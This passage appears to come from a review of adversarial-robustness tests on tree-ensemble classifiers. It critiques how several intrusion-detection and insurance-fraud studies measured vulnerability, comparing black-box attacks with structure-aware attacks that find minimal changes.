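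This could happen if the forest relied on a few features with thresholds very close to ordinary values. The inputs included timestamps and flow identifiers, which might reveal when an attack was recorded rather than how it behaves. A data-processing error, such as scaling the forest's inputs differently from its training data, could produce the same pattern.

A structure-aware attack could help distinguish these explanations. It would find the smallest change that flips the classification of a given flow and show which thresholds that change crosses. Repeating the attack with timestamps and identifiers fixed would show whether the forest is still fragile when an attacker can change only the traffic itself. In the intrusion-detection study described earlier, tree ensembles resisted almost every attack restricted in this way.

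Minimal distances would also have been more informative than the study's "CLEVER scores", which it presents as estimates of the smallest change that causes an error. The formula for these scores averages the distances between flows of the same type. It doesn't involve the model, so it can't measure how robust the model is.

### Random noise on an insurance model

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, June 2025) has the weakest test, which uses 1,000 insurance records. Its main attack trains a neural network to generate records that a fraud detector accepts as legitimate, and it succeeds 99% of the time against XGBoost. But the network builds the records from random numbers, so the success rate doesn't show how much a fraudster would have to change a particular claim.

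The only other attack on XGBoost adds normally distributed noise to a record and tries again until the model makes a mistake. At the highest noise setting, 0.5 on normalised features, accuracy falls from 81.4% to 7%. However, random noise changes many fields at once and is unlikely to find the smallest change that causes a mistake.

Pang and Li explain that they couldn't use gradient attacks on XGBoost, and add that attack libraries don't support such models. The second claim isn't true of attacks in general, because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which they used, has black-box attacks that work on XGBoost.

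The model was trained on only 750 records, so it was probably small enough for an exact solver. In the leaf-tuple experiments, the exact solver took 0.08 seconds per input on a 20-tree diabetes model trained on 614 rows. An insurer could keep the fields that a claimant can't falsify unchanged, such as a verified postcode, and find the smallest change to the others that gets a fraudulent claim accepted. It would then know which fields to check by hand.

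### When a black-box test is the right one

Black-box attacks often match the real threat better. A scammer can usually submit inputs to a fraud detector but can't download its trees. The number of queries matters to the scammer as well as the size of the change, because thousands of near-identical claims would attract attention. A structure-aware attack makes no such queries, so a test that uses one can't measure how many the scammer would need.

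A black-box attack also works on any model, which makes it easier to compare a forest with a neural network. It can test the whole system, including the steps that turn a website or a claim into features, whereas an attack on the trees alone may find a combination of features that no real input produces. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the black-box attack even beat the region-based attack on several forests.

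But a model that survives black-box attacks may be safe only while its trees stay secret. None of the three recent studies also runs a structure-aware attack, so they can't show how much the models depend on that secrecy. In older experiments, Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Hein ran both kinds of attack on the same trees. If a black-box attack leaves accuracy at 80% and a structure-aware attack leaves it at 60% within the same budget, at least a fifth of the inputs are vulnerable in ways that the first attack missed. An attacker with a copy of the model could exploit these vulnerabilities.
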